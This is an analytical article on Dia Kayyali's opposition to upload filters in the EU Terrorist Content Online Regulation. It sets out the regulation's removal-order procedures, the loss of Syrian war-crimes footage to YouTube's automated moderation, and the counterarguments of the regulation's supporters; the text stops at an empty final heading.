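# Dia Kayyali's opposition to upload filters in the EU Terrorist Content Online Regulation

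## The regulation and Kayyali's part in the campaign against it

Regulation (EU) 2021/784, also called TERREG or the TCO Regulation, lets national authorities order online services to take down terrorist content within one hour. Dia Kayyali, a digital rights advocate, campaigned against it from 2018, arguing that it would push companies toward automatic filters that delete evidence of war crimes along with propaganda. Supporters answered that voluntary removal had been too slow and inconsistent, and that the law protects journalism and research.

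Kayyali opposed the law while working at two organisations. At WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, Kayyali was Tech and Advocacy Program Manager, a title WITNESS was already using around May 2018. Kayyali later became Associate Director for Advocacy at Mnemonic, the parent organisation of the Syrian Archive and of similar archives for Yemen and Sudan, which save online footage of conflicts before it disappears. The Conversationalist's *Dia Kayyali* (2021), a magazine author profile created in February 2021, gives the Mnemonic title. Kayyali had apparently left by November 2022, since Bread&Net's *Dia Kayyali* (2022), a conference biography, uses the phrase "served most recently" for that job. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dia Kayyali*, Kayyali's career in the field began at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group that also fought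 the regulation.

### How a removal order works

The regulation covers hosting service providers ("platforms"), such as YouTube or a small forum, that store what users upload and publish it to a potentially unlimited audience. A platform can be based anywhere if it has a substantial connection to the EU, such as a significant number of users there. The regulation does not cover email or private messaging. Article 2 defines terrorist content as material that incites terrorist offences, solicits people to commit them or to take part in a terrorist group, gives instructions for weapons or attacks, or threatens an attack. Glorifying terrorist offences can count as incitement if it creates a danger that someone will commit one.

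Each member state names one or more competent authorities to issue removal orders. These may be administrative bodies, police forces or courts. The authority fills in a standard form with the exact web address of the item, its reasons for treating the item as terrorist content and the available routes of appeal. It signs the form electronically and sends it to the contact point that every platform must maintain. The platform must delete the item or block access to it throughout the EU within one hour of receiving the order. Users outside the EU may still be able to see a blocked item.

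An authority must explain the procedures and deadlines to a platform at least 12 hours before first sending it an order. Euronews (2019) reported that Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) added this step to help smaller platforms. The notice need not identify the offending item, and the authority can skip the notice in a justified emergency, such as when the content shows an ongoing attack.

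The one-hour deadline is somewhat flexible. If the removal order contains manifest errors or too little information, the platform can ask for clarification, and the hour starts when it receives the answer. Force majeure also suspends the deadline, as do technical or operational obstacles that are not the platform's fault. The articles do not settle whether a volunteer administrator who is asleep when an order arrives has such an excuse.

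After removing the item, the platform tells the authority when it did so and makes information about the removal available to the uploader, who can ask for the reasons or a copy of the order. The authority can forbid any disclosure for up to six weeks on public security grounds, and can extend the ban for another six weeks.

Article 6 requires the platform to keep the material it has removed, and the related data, for six months. They are kept for reviews and complaints about the removal, and for preventing, investigating and prosecuting terrorist offences. The article does not list war crimes investigations as such, or archiving, among these purposes. An authority or court can extend the six months only while a review is still under way. The duty does not cover videos that a platform deletes purely under its own rules.

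An uploader who wants an item restored has to find out how it was removed, because that determines how they can contest the removal. Platforms must run a complaints procedure and answer within two weeks, but only for removals they made through "specific measures", the wider precautions that an authority can require of them. The uploader has to challenge a removal order in the courts of the state that issued it, so a videographer in Idlib could have to litigate in Paris or Warsaw.

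Member states set the penalties for platforms that break the rules. Article 18 specifies an amount only for systematic or persistent failure to meet the one-hour deadline, which can bring fines of up to 4% of the platform's global turnover in the preceding business year. Authorities can also penalise a platform for applying its specific measures carelessly. Under recital 45, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, member states should ensure that penalties do not encourage the removal of material that is not terrorist content. Still, a company lawyer comparing the risks of missing deadlines and deleting too much will find a specified fine only for missing deadlines.

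### Orders that cross a border

A competent authority can send an order to a platform based in another member state, and Article 4 gives the platform's home state a chance to check it. Suppose a Spanish authority sends an order at noon to a platform with its European seat in Ireland. The Spanish authority must send a copy to its Irish counterpart at the same time. The platform still has to act by one o'clock, but in a way that lets it restore the item.

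The Irish authority may now examine the order on its own initiative, and has 72 hours from receiving the copy, until noon on Thursday, to object. It can object only if the order "seriously or manifestly" infringes the regulation or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so an order that is merely doubtful stands. The platform can force an examination by sending a reasoned request within 48 hours, by noon on Wednesday. The Irish authority must then decide within 72 hours of the request, by noon on Saturday at the latest. An uploader has the same right, but the 48 hours start when the platform supplies the reasons or a copy of the order, which can be weeks later if the Spanish authority has ordered the platform to keep silent.

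If the Irish authority finds an infringement, the order loses its legal effect and the platform must restore the item immediately, unless its own terms forbid the content. This all happens after the removal, so a wrongful order against news footage of an attack will have done most of its damage by the time it lapses.

### Specific measures and upload filters

Removal orders deal with one item at a time. The home state's authority can also declare a platform "exposed" to terrorist content, on objective grounds such as two or more final removal orders in the previous 12 months. The platform must then take specific measures and report on them within three months, and every year after that. Under Article 5, these measures can include more staff, technical means of finding and removing content, or better tools for users to flag it.

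Those technical means include upload filters, the part of the law that Kayyali fought hardest. This software screens files as users upload them and can block a file before anyone sees it. Engineers build such filters in two quite different ways.

A matching filter recognises copies of known files. It computes a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, from each upload and looks it up in a database of hashes of files that somebody has already judged to be terrorist content. Some hashing methods can also catch a copy that a user has cropped or compressed. Several large companies share such a database through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body. The method is fast and inexpensive, but it repeats any mistakes in the original judgements. WITNESS (2018) warned that an error in the shared database would spread to all the forum's members unless somebody corrected it.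 A hash also holds no information about who is uploading a file or why, so an execution video has the same hash on an Islamic State channel as in an archive that documents Islamic State's crimes.

A classifier handles files that nobody has reviewed. Engineers train a machine-learning model on examples labelled as terrorist or harmless, which then scores every new upload. The company picks a threshold above which it blocks the file or passes it to a human reviewer. One problem is that terrorist files are rare, so even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless files than terrorist ones. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads a day, of which 100 are terrorist content, and its classifier catches 99% of those but wrongly flags one harmless file in a thousand. It will flag 99 terrorist files and about 1,000 harmless ones. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more terrorist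 content through.

Recital 18 of the European Commission's 2018 draft, *Proposal for a Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, covers both methods. It mentions checks against databases of known terrorist content and, separately, "reliable technical tools to identify new terrorist content". Campaigners sometimes blurred the two. WITNESS (2020), for example, described upload filters as machine-learning algorithms and did not mention database matching, although Kayyali's first post had covered both.

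### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 12 September 2018. Six months earlier, it had issued a non-binding recommendation that platforms respond within an hour to referrals, which are notices asking a platform to check content against its own rules. The proposal introduced removal orders and made one hour the legal deadline for complying with them.

On 6 December 2018, a majority of national ministers in the Council of the EU approved a "general approach", the Council's opening position for talks with Parliament. According to a Politico report that WITNESS quoted, Finland, the Czech Republic and Denmark said they could not support it, and Slovakia was among those asking for more time. The quotation is in an update to Kayyali's first post against the proposal, which WITNESS published on the day of the meeting; Global Voices' *EU proposal pushes tech companies to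 tackle ‘terrorist content’ with AI* (2019) names Kayyali as its writer. Until then, WITNESS had aimed its policy work mainly at companies. In January 2019 it joined 25 other organisations and individuals in a letter to Daniel Dalton, the British MEP in charge of the proposal, according to WITNESS (2019).

Parliament adopted its first-reading position on 17 April 2019 by 308 votes to 204, with 70 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Prévention de la diffusion de contenus à caractère terroriste en ligne* (2019). The Greens/EFA group tried unsuccessfully to replace the one-hour limit with a duty to remove content as soon as possible. But in *Parliament improves the text to protect our freedoms* (2019), the group welcomed a position that "clearly excluded" automatic filters from the measures a platform might have to take.

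European elections followed in May 2019, and a Polish MEP, Patryk Jaki, later took over the file. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2020, and member states' representatives examined it on 16 December (Council of the European Union, 2021). The Council adopted the text on 16 March 2021. Nine days later, Human Rights Watch (2021) published a joint letter urging MEPs to reject it, with Mnemonic and WITNESS among the signatories.

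Parliament approved the regulation on 28 April 2021 after a debate but without a vote. Paulic explains in *European Parliament validates Regulation on removal of terrorist content online* that no vote was held because this was a second reading and MEPs had made no changes to the Council's text. There is therefore no tally of how MEPs stood on the final wording. The 308 votes sometimes cited as its majority were cast in 2019 by an earlier Parliament on a different text. The presidents of Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 29 April, and it has applied since 7 June 2022.

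### The campaign's demands and the final text

In April 2021, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) listed five demands that civil society groups had made to EU lawmakers. The table compares each demand with the Commission's proposal and the law as adopted.

| Demand | Commission proposal, September 2018 | Adopted regulation, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the one-hour limit | Article 4: one hour from receipt, with an exception for force majeure or practical impossibility | Article 3: still one hour. Adds 12 hours' notice before an authority's first order to a platform, and names technical and operational reasons as possible grounds for delay |
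| Let only the platform's home state issue orders | Articles 4 and 15: any member state could issue an order and use coercive measures to enforce it; no check by the home state | Articles 3 and 4: any member state can still issue an order, but the home state can cancel its effect after a check lasting up to 72 hours |
| Leave decisions on legality to a court or an independent administrative authority | Recital 13: states could choose an administrative, law enforcement or judicial body | Recital 35: the same choice. Article 13 adds that the authority may not take instructions from any other body in this work |
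| Do not impose upload or re-upload filters | Article 6: after three months without agreement, an authority could impose specific proactive measures, and these could include automated tools | Article 5: an authority can demand further measures, but the platform chooses them and has no obligation to use automated tools |
| Exempt educational, artistic, journalistic and research material | Recital 9: "adequately" protect educational, journalistic and research content; no mention of art | Article 1: none of the four counts as terrorist content, nor does material meant to prevent or counter terrorism, subject to an assessment of its "true purpose" |

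The campaign was most successful on the last two demands. It was least successful on the third because a police force can still issue orders, although the ban on outside instructions partly addresses the concern about political control. On the first two, the negotiators kept the power that critics wanted removed but made its use subject to a procedure.

The exemption in Article 1 is legally binding, whereas the Commission had proposed only a sentence in the preamble. But it depends on the purpose for which material is posted, which somebody has to assess. It does not name human rights documentation. A bystander who films the aftermath of an airstrike and posts the clip without comment is not obviously a journalist or researcher, and would have to rely on a generous reading of those terms or on recital 12, which also mentions raising awareness against terrorist activity.

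Both sides have at times described the law's provisions on filters loosely. Kayyali's post of December 2018 warned that the proposal "would actually require" opaque filters and algorithms. This was too strong for platforms in general, but nearly accurate for any platform with a final removal order against it, because an authority could have imposed automated tools there. Recital 19 of the Commission's proposal even allowed for exceptions to the EU's ban on general monitoring obligations. The negotiators removed the power to impose automated tools. Article 5(8) of the final regulation bars authorities from requiring platforms to use them, and EFF called this the most important of the improvements.

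The same text leaves platforms free to filter. Recital 25 confirms that they may use automated tools if they consider them appropriate and necessary, and Article 5 lists "technical means" of identifying and removing content first among its examples. A platform that has just been classed as exposed, and has three months to report on its measures, can decide that a filter is the cheapest way to comply. When a platform uses technical tools as a specific measure, Article 5(3) requires safeguards against wrongful removal, in particular human oversight and verification, so EFF was not quite right to complain that the law encouraged such tools "without any guarantee of human oversight". Such a platform must also publish yearly figures on removals, complaints and reinstatements. The Article 5(3) safeguards do not cover a filter that a platform runs under its own terms of service when no decision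 has classed it as exposed.

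## Kayyali's case and the Syrian evidence behind it

Kayyali's campaign grew out of a filter that YouTube ran under its own terms of service. In June 2017 Google, YouTube's owner, announced that it would use machine learning to detect extremist videos. Syrian groups that worked with WITNESS began to report missing videos in July. In August, Kayyali and Althaibani, in *Vital Human Rights Evidence in Syria is Disappearing from YouTube* (2017), described how YouTube had taken down a channel with more than 32,000 videos of the war, run by the Violations Documentation Center, a Syrian monitoring group. The group regained access to its videos, but the public still could not see the channel when the post appeared.

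Kayyali and Althaibani sympathised with the wish to remove extremist material, but objected that the new system had hit groups that collect such material to expose the people who made it. Airwars, which monitors international airstrikes, lost at least ten videos in the same weeks, according to CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017), and some had been online for three years without trouble. YouTube reinstated them after Airwars complained in public. By the time the Commission proposed the regulation in September 2018, Kayyali had spent a year dealing with the mistakes of one company's filter.

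### From a short deadline to lost evidence

Kayyali argues that the law leads platforms to remove evidence and journalism along with propaganda. A platform that has one hour to act and risks a fine of up to 4% of its turnover has no time for careful human review, so it automates. Automated tools cannot distinguish propaganda from footage posted to expose it.

The first step in the argument, from removal orders to filters, is weaker than it looks. A removal order gives the exact address of an item that an authority has already judged. The platform needs someone on duty at all hours to delete the item, but it doesn't need software to find it. The pressure to filter is less direct. A platform that blocks material at upload will receive fewer orders, and so runs less risk of an authority declaring it exposed to terrorist content. In 2018 Kayyali could also point to the proposed power to impose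 automated tools, but negotiators later removed it. After that, the prediction depended on how companies would respond to the incentive to reduce orders.

The claim about automated tools has better support, some of it from YouTube. Juniper Downs, its director of public policy, told The Intercept for *YouTube and Facebook Are Removing Evidence of Atrocities* (2017) that a clip of an attack may be news when a journalist uploads it and glorification when another user does. A filter that looks only at the images cannot detect that difference. Al Jaloud, Al Khatib and colleagues, including Kayyali, went further in *Caught in the Net* (2019), published jointly by EFF, the Syrian Archive and WITNESS. They wrote that distinguishing activism, counter-speech and satire about extremism from actual extremism is difficult for human reviewers and impossible for machines to do consistently. "Impossible"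 is probably too strong, since software can also read a caption or consider who owns a channel. Kayyali pointed out in a December 2018 post that many of the lost videos carried such clues.

If people find the distinction difficult too, more time for human review may not save the footage. Until March 2020, YouTube maintained that people checked every video its systems flagged as terrorist or violent extremist before removing it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (2020). If that is accurate, human reviewers approved the mass removals of 2017. Kayyali's objection at the time was partly about knowledge of the conflicts. Kayyali asked in The Intercept, "Who designs this AI? What was their understanding of these conflicts?" and argued that companies should pay people to stay in contact with groups in conflict zones.

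Since terrorist files are rare, most of what a filter flags may be harmless, and some kinds of harmless uploads may be flagged more often than others. In an invented example, a filter wrongly flags 1% of 999,000 harmless uploads, or 9,990 items. If 2,000 of those uploads are war footage from Syria and the filter flags a fifth of them, the people filming the war lose 400 videos, but those errors hardly affect the overall error rate.

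On real platforms, mistakes may make up a much smaller share of removals. Facebook removed 6.3 million items as "terrorist propaganda" in the first three months of 2020 and restored 222,100, or about 3.5% of that number, according to figures collected by Human Rights Watch. Most of the restorations happened without an appeal. The true error rate could be much higher, because Facebook could restore only the mistakes that it or a user had noticed. No major social media company published its error rate in 2019, according to Al Jaloud and colleagues.

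### The campaign's texts, 2018 to 2021

Kayyali's December 2018 post set out most of the objections that later texts repeated. One was that companies kept their algorithms and training data secret, and no outsider had ever audited them. WITNESS had to work out how the tools behaved from patterns and hearsay.

The shared hash database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism raised the same problem across many companies at once. Al Jaloud and colleagues contrasted it with the databases that platforms use against child abuse images, which law enforcement oversees. The forum's database had no external oversight, and human rights groups could not inspect it. By July 2020 it contained over 300,000 hashes. Human Rights Watch expected small companies to delete every match automatically because they lack the staff to review each one. These objections concern a risk, as neither the 2018 post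 nor *Caught in the Net* identifies a human rights video that had ended up in the database, although outsiders would struggle to find one without seeing the entries.

Kayyali also objected that the proposal would let corporations and loosely defined "competent authorities" make the decisions. Courts offer more due process than companies, and people can read and litigate the standards courts apply. National terrorism laws also differ. Kayyali gave the example of Spain, where a single law prohibits both glorifying terrorism and humiliating its victims, although these are very different kinds of speech.

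The last objection concerned countries outside the EU. Reporters Without Borders had called a 2017 Russian law a copy of Germany's NetzDG, a law on the rapid removal of illegal content from social media. Kayyali expected governments with poor human rights records to borrow from the terrorism regulation in the same way. The Russian example shows that governments cite European laws to justify their own, but not that Russia would have censored less without a German model.

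WITNESS made these points to Parliament in the joint letter of 28 January 2019. The other signatories included Amnesty International, Reporters Without Borders, the Syrian Archive and Alexa Koenig of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley. The signatories argued that the regulation "essentially forces companies to bypass due process" and that it didn't reflect how violent groups recruit online. They asked Parliament to reconsider the existing directives and study what was needed, and then "start again from scratch" if the need for rapid removal turned out to be real.

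The letter also makes the campaign's boldest factual claim, that machine learning had created "hundreds of thousands of false positives", but its evidence doesn't quite support this. The signatories cited the Syrian Archive's finding that hundreds of thousands of videos had gone missing after June 2017, and added that these included videos made by the perpetrators of abuses, as well as footage of shelling and demonstrations. Some of the perpetrators' videos may well have been propaganda that YouTube's filter correctly caught under the company's rules, however valuable they were as evidence.

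Parliament did not start again, and in March 2019 WITNESS was asking supporters to phone members of the civil liberties committee before its vote. WITNESS's *Civil Liberties Committee of the European Parliament Ready To Vote* (2019) called the committee's draft weak because it kept the one-hour limit and a broad definition of terrorist content. EFF later noted that the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency had also found the definition too broad that year.

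The text had changed by the time of the joint letter of 25 March 2021, and the 61 signatories acknowledged that the negotiations had solved a number of problems. They no longer claimed that the law would force companies to filter, only that the short deadline "strongly incentivises" it. They still wanted courts or independent authorities to issue the orders, and they objected to cross-border orders because of what they called serious threats to the rule of law in certain member states. A heading in the letter described such orders as coming "without any checks", but in the paragraph below it the signatories more fairly acknowledged the check by the affected state and called it inadequate. In the title of a signed post for Mnemonic that day, Kayyali called the regulation "disastrous" and told MEPs that it was not too late to vote no.

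### What the archive's figures count

The 2021 letter, like the earlier texts, relied on the Syrian Archive for its evidence. The archive selects accounts that post human rights material and copies their posts to its own servers. Every month it runs a script to check whether the originals are still online, according to a Thomson Reuters Foundation report in the Taipei Times (2020). This method doesn't require YouTube's help, but it can't show why a video disappeared.

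Campaigners and journalists have drawn quite different numbers from this work. Hadi Al Khatib, the archive's co-founder, gave early counts to The New Arab in September 2017. He presented a later one in *YouTube Is Erasing History* (2019), a New York Times opinion video that he co-produced with Kayyali, according to CJR's *YouTube takedowns are making it hard to document war crimes* (2019). The most recent numbers are in AFP's *Activists in race to save digital trace of Syria war* (2021).

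| Date of count | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | About 180 channels | Syria-related channels shut since June, from a review of around 900 groups and individuals | The New Arab |
| 2017 | 10% | Share of the archive that automated removal deleted that year | The New York Times |
| May 2019 | At least 206,077 videos | Videos of rights violations that became unavailable on YouTube from 2011 onward | Al Jaloud and colleagues |
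| June 2020 | 361,061 of 1,748,358 videos (21%) | Archived YouTube videos no longer online, for any reason | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2021 | Almost a quarter | Share of the collection no longer on YouTube | AFP |
| March 2021 | More than 650,000 videos | Videos restored since 2017 with the archive's help | AFP |

Each count of missing videos applies to a single moment, because the number falls when YouTube restores a channel and rises when anybody deletes one. The 650,000 is a running total over almost four years, so it makes no sense to subtract it from those counts. The number still missing may also have been smaller. A quarter of a collection the size of the archive's in June 2020 would be about 437,000 videos.

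Individual channels have a large effect on these totals. By September 2017 YouTube had restored about 400,000 videos by reopening only about 20 channels, and was still deciding about another 150,000 videos. Reporters have also occasionally confused the units. The Intercept wrote that YouTube's system had shut down 900 groups and individuals almost overnight, but 900 was apparently the number that Al Khatib had reviewed.

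The most informative episode began on 16 March 2020, when YouTube announced that, because of the pandemic, its systems would start removing some content without human review. In June Jeff Deutch, a researcher at the archive, told the Taipei Times that the rate of takedowns had "roughly doubled" since the start of the year, from 13% to 20%. That is an increase of about half. The 20% appears to be the share of the whole collection that was missing, since it is close to the Human Rights Watch figure for the same month. Even so, a rise of seven percentage points in half a year is large. YouTube acknowledged in a transparency report quoted by AFP that it was removing more content that might not break its rules.

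This is the closest thing to a test of Kayyali's claim that less human review means more wrongful removals, and the result supported it. One of the people affected was Baraa Razzouk, a 21-year-old student journalist in Idlib, who lost more than a dozen videos of bombings, protests and daily life. YouTube admitted an error and restored 17 of them, but only after the Thomson Reuters Foundation asked about the account.

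### What a lost video can cost

Some uploaders cannot appeal when their material is removed. Al-Mutez Billah, a Syrian citizen-journalist, used a YouTube channel to record airstrikes and jihadist takeovers. Islamic State executed him for it when he was 21. Three years later, in 2017, YouTube's software deleted the channel, and nobody could get it restored because its owner was dead, AFP reported. Al Jaloud and colleagues describe the same difficulty when an uploader is in prison or has no access to email, both common in war.

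The campaign's main example of the legal value of video is the case of Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander. The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for his arrest in August 2017 over the killing of 33 people in seven incidents, and a second warrant in July 2018 over another incident. Human Rights Watch describes the case as the first in which social media videos played a key role in prompting the court to investigate particular crimes.

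Al-Werfalli's own unit had posted some of those videos. So the most incriminating footage can be what a filter against violent extremism is meant to catch, and even a perfectly accurate filter would remove it. Human Rights Watch therefore accepted that companies should promptly take down material that incites violence, but wanted them to preserve it where investigators could reach it. It criticised the draft regulation but saw some promise in the duty to keep removed content for six months. The court's investigators saved the al-Werfalli videos because they were following the crimes as they happened, but they usually begin years later.

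Some investigators can also recover more deleted material than others. In 2017 a Swedish court sentenced Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a former Syrian rebel, to life in prison for taking part in the execution of captured soldiers. He claimed that a lengthy trial had preceded the killings. The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, used YouTube videos and posts from a deleted Facebook account to show that no more than 48 hours had passed between the announcement of the rebels' attack and the executions. Attorps could subpoena the deleted account, but the International Criminal Court, archives and journalists cannot subpoena American companies, so they lose much more when a post is taken down. Even so, Attorps told The Intercept that removals left him "worried" as a prosecutor in this field but "a bit relieved" as a citizen.

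### From YouTube's errors to the effects of the law

YouTube made all these removals under its own rules, before the regulation applied. Some of those rules have little to do with terrorism. In the first three months of 2020, violent or graphic content accounted for 11.4% of the videos YouTube took down, and the promotion of violence and violent extremism for 4.2%. A clip of a barrel bomb attack can break the rule on graphic content even if nobody mistakes it for propaganda, so defeating the regulation would not have protected it.

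Some videos are missing because their uploaders deleted them, not because YouTube did, and sometimes the reason is that the footage is embarrassing. In 2015 the US-led coalition against Islamic State posted a video of an airstrike on what it called a car-bomb factory near Mosul. The buildings were the homes of Bassim Razzo and his brother, and the strike killed four members of the family. Human Rights Watch reports that the coalition took the video down in November 2016, after a journalist asked about it, and from January 2017 removed all its airstrike videos from YouTube. The archive's monthly check would record such a deletion in the same way as a filter's mistake.

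By June 2020, about 12% of the tweets the Syrian Archive had saved were gone from Twitter, compared with 21% of its saved videos from YouTube. The gap is consistent with the view that YouTube's filter removed an unusually large share of this material, but Twitter was also closing accounts over terrorism, so its figure is only a rough guide to how much disappears anyway. A sample of ordinary YouTube videos of the same age would be a better baseline, but the archive's figures don't include one.

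Despite these doubts, there is still evidence of errors. YouTube closed whole channels soon after it introduced its new system, then reopened many of them and in some cases admitted its mistake. How much the law would add to such errors depends on what each platform was already doing. Automated systems flagged 93.4% of the videos that YouTube removed in early 2020, so the law could hardly push it into filtering, though it could lead it to lower the threshold for removal or to rely less on human reviewers. A small video site might install its first filter because of the law. The Syrian figures come almost entirely from YouTube, and the archive couldn't test Facebook because Facebook restricts outside researchers' access to its data.

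However, experts from civil society and academia interviewed by the EU Fundamental Rights Agency (2025) recalled that the major platforms stepped up moderation when the Commission proposed the regulation, apparently in the hope of avoiding it. If they are right, the proposal led to some of the removals after September 2018, before it became law. It can't explain the 2017 wave, which came earlier.

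## The case for the regulation and its answers to the critics

Supporters of the regulation, by contrast, worried that voluntary moderation left terrorist content online. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), which accompanied the proposal, reported 205 foiled, failed and completed terrorist attacks in the EU in 2017, with at least 68 people killed and more than 800 injured. The Commission argued that online propaganda contributes to such attacks by winning recruits and teaching them what to do.

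Some of the officials' evidence came from VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism. Of a set of convicted terrorists in the UK, 32% had used online resources to prepare their attacks, and 54% had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they planned. The officials also cited a teenage girl in Denmark who was convicted in 2017 of trying to make bombs for attacks on two schools. She had become radicalised within a few months through the internet and chat contacts. Another case was the man who attacked a Thalys train in August 2015. According to the Paris prosecutor, he boarded the train and then listened to a YouTube recording that urged followers to take up arms.

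These facts show that attackers, like nearly everyone, use the internet, but not how many would have stopped if a platform had removed a particular file sooner. A removal order could have covered the YouTube recording, but the regulation excludes private messaging, so it may not have applied to the Danish girl's chats. The European Union is more careful about causes in recital 5 of the adopted text, where it calls terrorist content "a catalyst" for radicalisation and accepts that it is not the only factor.

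In its December 2020 Counter-Terrorism Agenda, the Commission also wrote that the use of social media was "often becoming an integral part of the attack itself", as quoted in DW's *Rights groups slam EU online terrorist content law* (2021). Patryk Jaki, Parliament's rapporteur during the law's last stages, said in a statement that terrorists "recruit, share propaganda and coordinate attacks on the internet", according to EUbusiness' *EU gives one hour deadline to remove online terrorist content* (2021). The civil liberties committee voted 52 to 14 to back Jaki's recommendation to adopt the text, according to the European Parliament's *Terrorist content online* (2021). The full Parliament never voted on the final wording, so the committee vote is the closest there is to a count of Parliament's support.

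### Uneven cooperation and differing national rules

The Commission had better evidence that voluntary cooperation was failing with some companies. It had worked with companies since 2015 through the EU Internet Forum, and in 2018 it asked 33 of them to report on their efforts. Only 14 did. By then Europol, the EU's police agency, had found terrorist content on more than 150 services. Companies removed 89% of the items that Europol referred to them in the last quarter of 2017, but only 61% in the following quarter. Facebook, YouTube, Microsoft and Twitter removed between 96% and 100%, so the shortfall was at other companies.

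A British government analysis also found that the four services hosting the most links to Islamic State propaganda had cut the number by about 80% in less than a year, while the next 16 had barely reduced theirs. Small and unregistered companies received 7% of Europol's referrals in 2015 and 68% by 2018.

This is the strongest argument for a binding law, because a voluntary forum has no power over a company that ignores it. It also means that YouTube, whose filter had deleted the Syrian videos, was not the Commission's main worry, since it was already removing nearly everything Europol sent it.

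The overall trend was less alarming than the proposal suggests. Of the 18 governments that described it to the Commission, 12 said the amount of terrorist content online had fallen, four saw no change and two reported an increase. They attributed the decline to Islamic State's military losses and the efforts of the large companies, but warned that the material was spreading to smaller services. Most of the countries hit hardest by terrorism wanted legislation, while others wanted more time to see what the voluntary measures would achieve.

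The other gap was the lack of a common law on orders to remove terrorist content. In most member states a court had to issue the order, but some let administrative bodies do so. Some set deadlines of 24 or 48 hours. Most powers to order removal applied only within criminal proceedings, which are of little use when the person who made a video is in a war zone. A small platform with users across Europe had to learn each country's procedure. Every company that answered the Commission's questionnaire on terrorist content was concerned about these differences, although many opposed further obligations. The regulation gave platforms a single form and deadline for removal orders.

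### Why one hour

Supporters wanted a short deadline because propaganda spreads fastest when it is new. According to the British analysis, people post a third of all links to a piece of Islamic State propaganda within an hour of its release, and three quarters within four hours.

Critics also complained that an hour is too short for careful review. The European Commission argued in its proposal that the time limit is justified because the authority has already assessed the content before it sends an order. On this view, the platform needs the hour only to find and delete the item. The Commission proposed no fixed deadline for referrals, which platforms have to assess themselves. The argument for the one-hour limit depends on the authority having judged well, because the platform has little time to notice a mistake.

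The standard example of the danger of terrorist content became the March 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, in which a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques and streamed the killings live on Facebook. In *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), the EU Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) uses the case to illustrate this danger and says that the attack has inspired numerous others. Anyone who saves such a video can post it again elsewhere, so each hour of delay in removing it can produce more copies for the authorities to track down.

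The Commission proposed the one-hour limit six months before the Christchurch attack, so the attack can't have been the reason for it. Removal orders are also poorly suited to livestreamed attacks. A livestream may be over before an official has filled in the form, and the order then has to identify every copy by its address. Software that recognises copies at upload can deal with thousands of them. Christchurch is therefore a better argument for hash matching than for a one-hour order, but hash matching at upload is the kind of filtering the critics feared.

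The Commission offered no evidence that a one-hour limit works better than a longer one. Its impact assessment compared three versions of the law, all with the same one-hour rule, so nobody estimated the effects of a limit of six or 24 hours. Some governments told the Commission that one hour was essential. Companies warned that strict limits would encourage them to remove too much.

The British figures don't settle the matter, because they count from the moment of release and the legal deadline counts from the arrival of an order. The Commission itself noted that the police units that look for terrorist content can take hours or days to find an item. If a unit sends an order 24 hours after a video's release, a one-hour limit gets the video removed within 25 hours of release, and a six-hour limit within 30. Either way, people will already have posted most of the links. Removal still helps,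 since every link to that copy stops working, but the extra five hours probably matter little. They matter much more when officials are watching an attack as it happens.

There was some evidence that companies could remove content within an hour. After the Commission's recommendation of March 2018, one company went from removing none of its referrals in that time to removing 66%, and another went from 8% to 52%. Most companies, large and small, were still missing the one-hour target.

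### The replies to the objections

Jaki called the law a "good and balanced text" when Parliament approved it, according to DW's *EU passes law to remove 'terrorist content' quickly* (2021). Supporters could point to a safeguard for each of the main objections.

The simplest reply to critics of filters is that no authority can make a platform use automated tools under the regulation. The Commission gave another in 2018, when its proposal still allowed authorities to impose such tools. It pointed out that the most affected companies already ran filters without public oversight, and argued that requiring them to report on those filters to national authorities would reduce wrongful removals. Its officials knew that filters made errors, since their impact assessment mentions press reports that software had mistaken footage from conflict zones for terrorist content. A footnote adds that nobody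 had independently checked the companies' claims about accuracy. Kayyali had made both points. Digital rights groups told the Commission that they preferred to keep the existing voluntary arrangements, under which YouTube had deleted the Syrian videos.

The ban on imposing filters answers the objection that the state would force platforms to install them, but platforms still have an incentive to use them. In June 2017 the European Council, made up of national leaders, called on industry to improve "automatic detection and removal". The promised oversight covers only platforms that an authority has declared exposed to terrorist content.

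Kayyali objects that software can't recognise the purpose of a video. The legal answer is the regulation's exemption for journalism, research, art and education. Recital 12 adds that when an uploader has editorial responsibility, whoever decides on a removal should take journalistic standards into account. This should protect broadcasters fairly well, at least from removal orders. The exemption helps a Syrian monitoring group only if someone recognises the purpose of its footage before removing it, and hash matching doesn't include that step. The exemption also doesn't stop a platform from deleting the video under its own rules.

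Cross-border orders drew the most political criticism. Eva Simon of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe warned in DW that Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, could demand the removal of content hosted in another country because he disliked it. Supporters replied that the platform's home state can cancel an abusive order. This power could stop a blatantly political order if the home state uses it. But Jaki also presented the law as a matter of "cooperation and trust between states", and an authority that trusts its neighbours has less reason to examine their orders. FRA later found that some authorities did rely on trust in this way.

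Supporters told critics who wanted a judge to approve each order that platforms and uploaders can go to court afterwards. This meets the basic requirement of a remedy, but not the demand for approval before removal. FRA notes that the European Court of Human Rights has doubted whether court review protects enough against abuse when it comes only afterwards and only on request. Delay is a particular problem for news. One platform employee told FRA that after half a year offline "the story is dead, the website is dead, the organisation is dead."

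The two sides came closest to agreement on the loss of evidence. Every government that answered the Commission's questionnaire on terrorism warned that companies' removals could damage investigations. The impact assessment considered three versions of the law. Only the most demanding included a duty to preserve removed content, and the Commission put that duty in its proposal. Platforms must also keep related data that would otherwise be lost, which can include the uploader's identity and login times. This data might help a court authenticate a video, but keeping it could worry activists who post anonymously.

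A preserved video can be restored if its uploader complains in time. Preservation helps war crimes investigators much less, because they usually start too late.

### Positions outside the two camps

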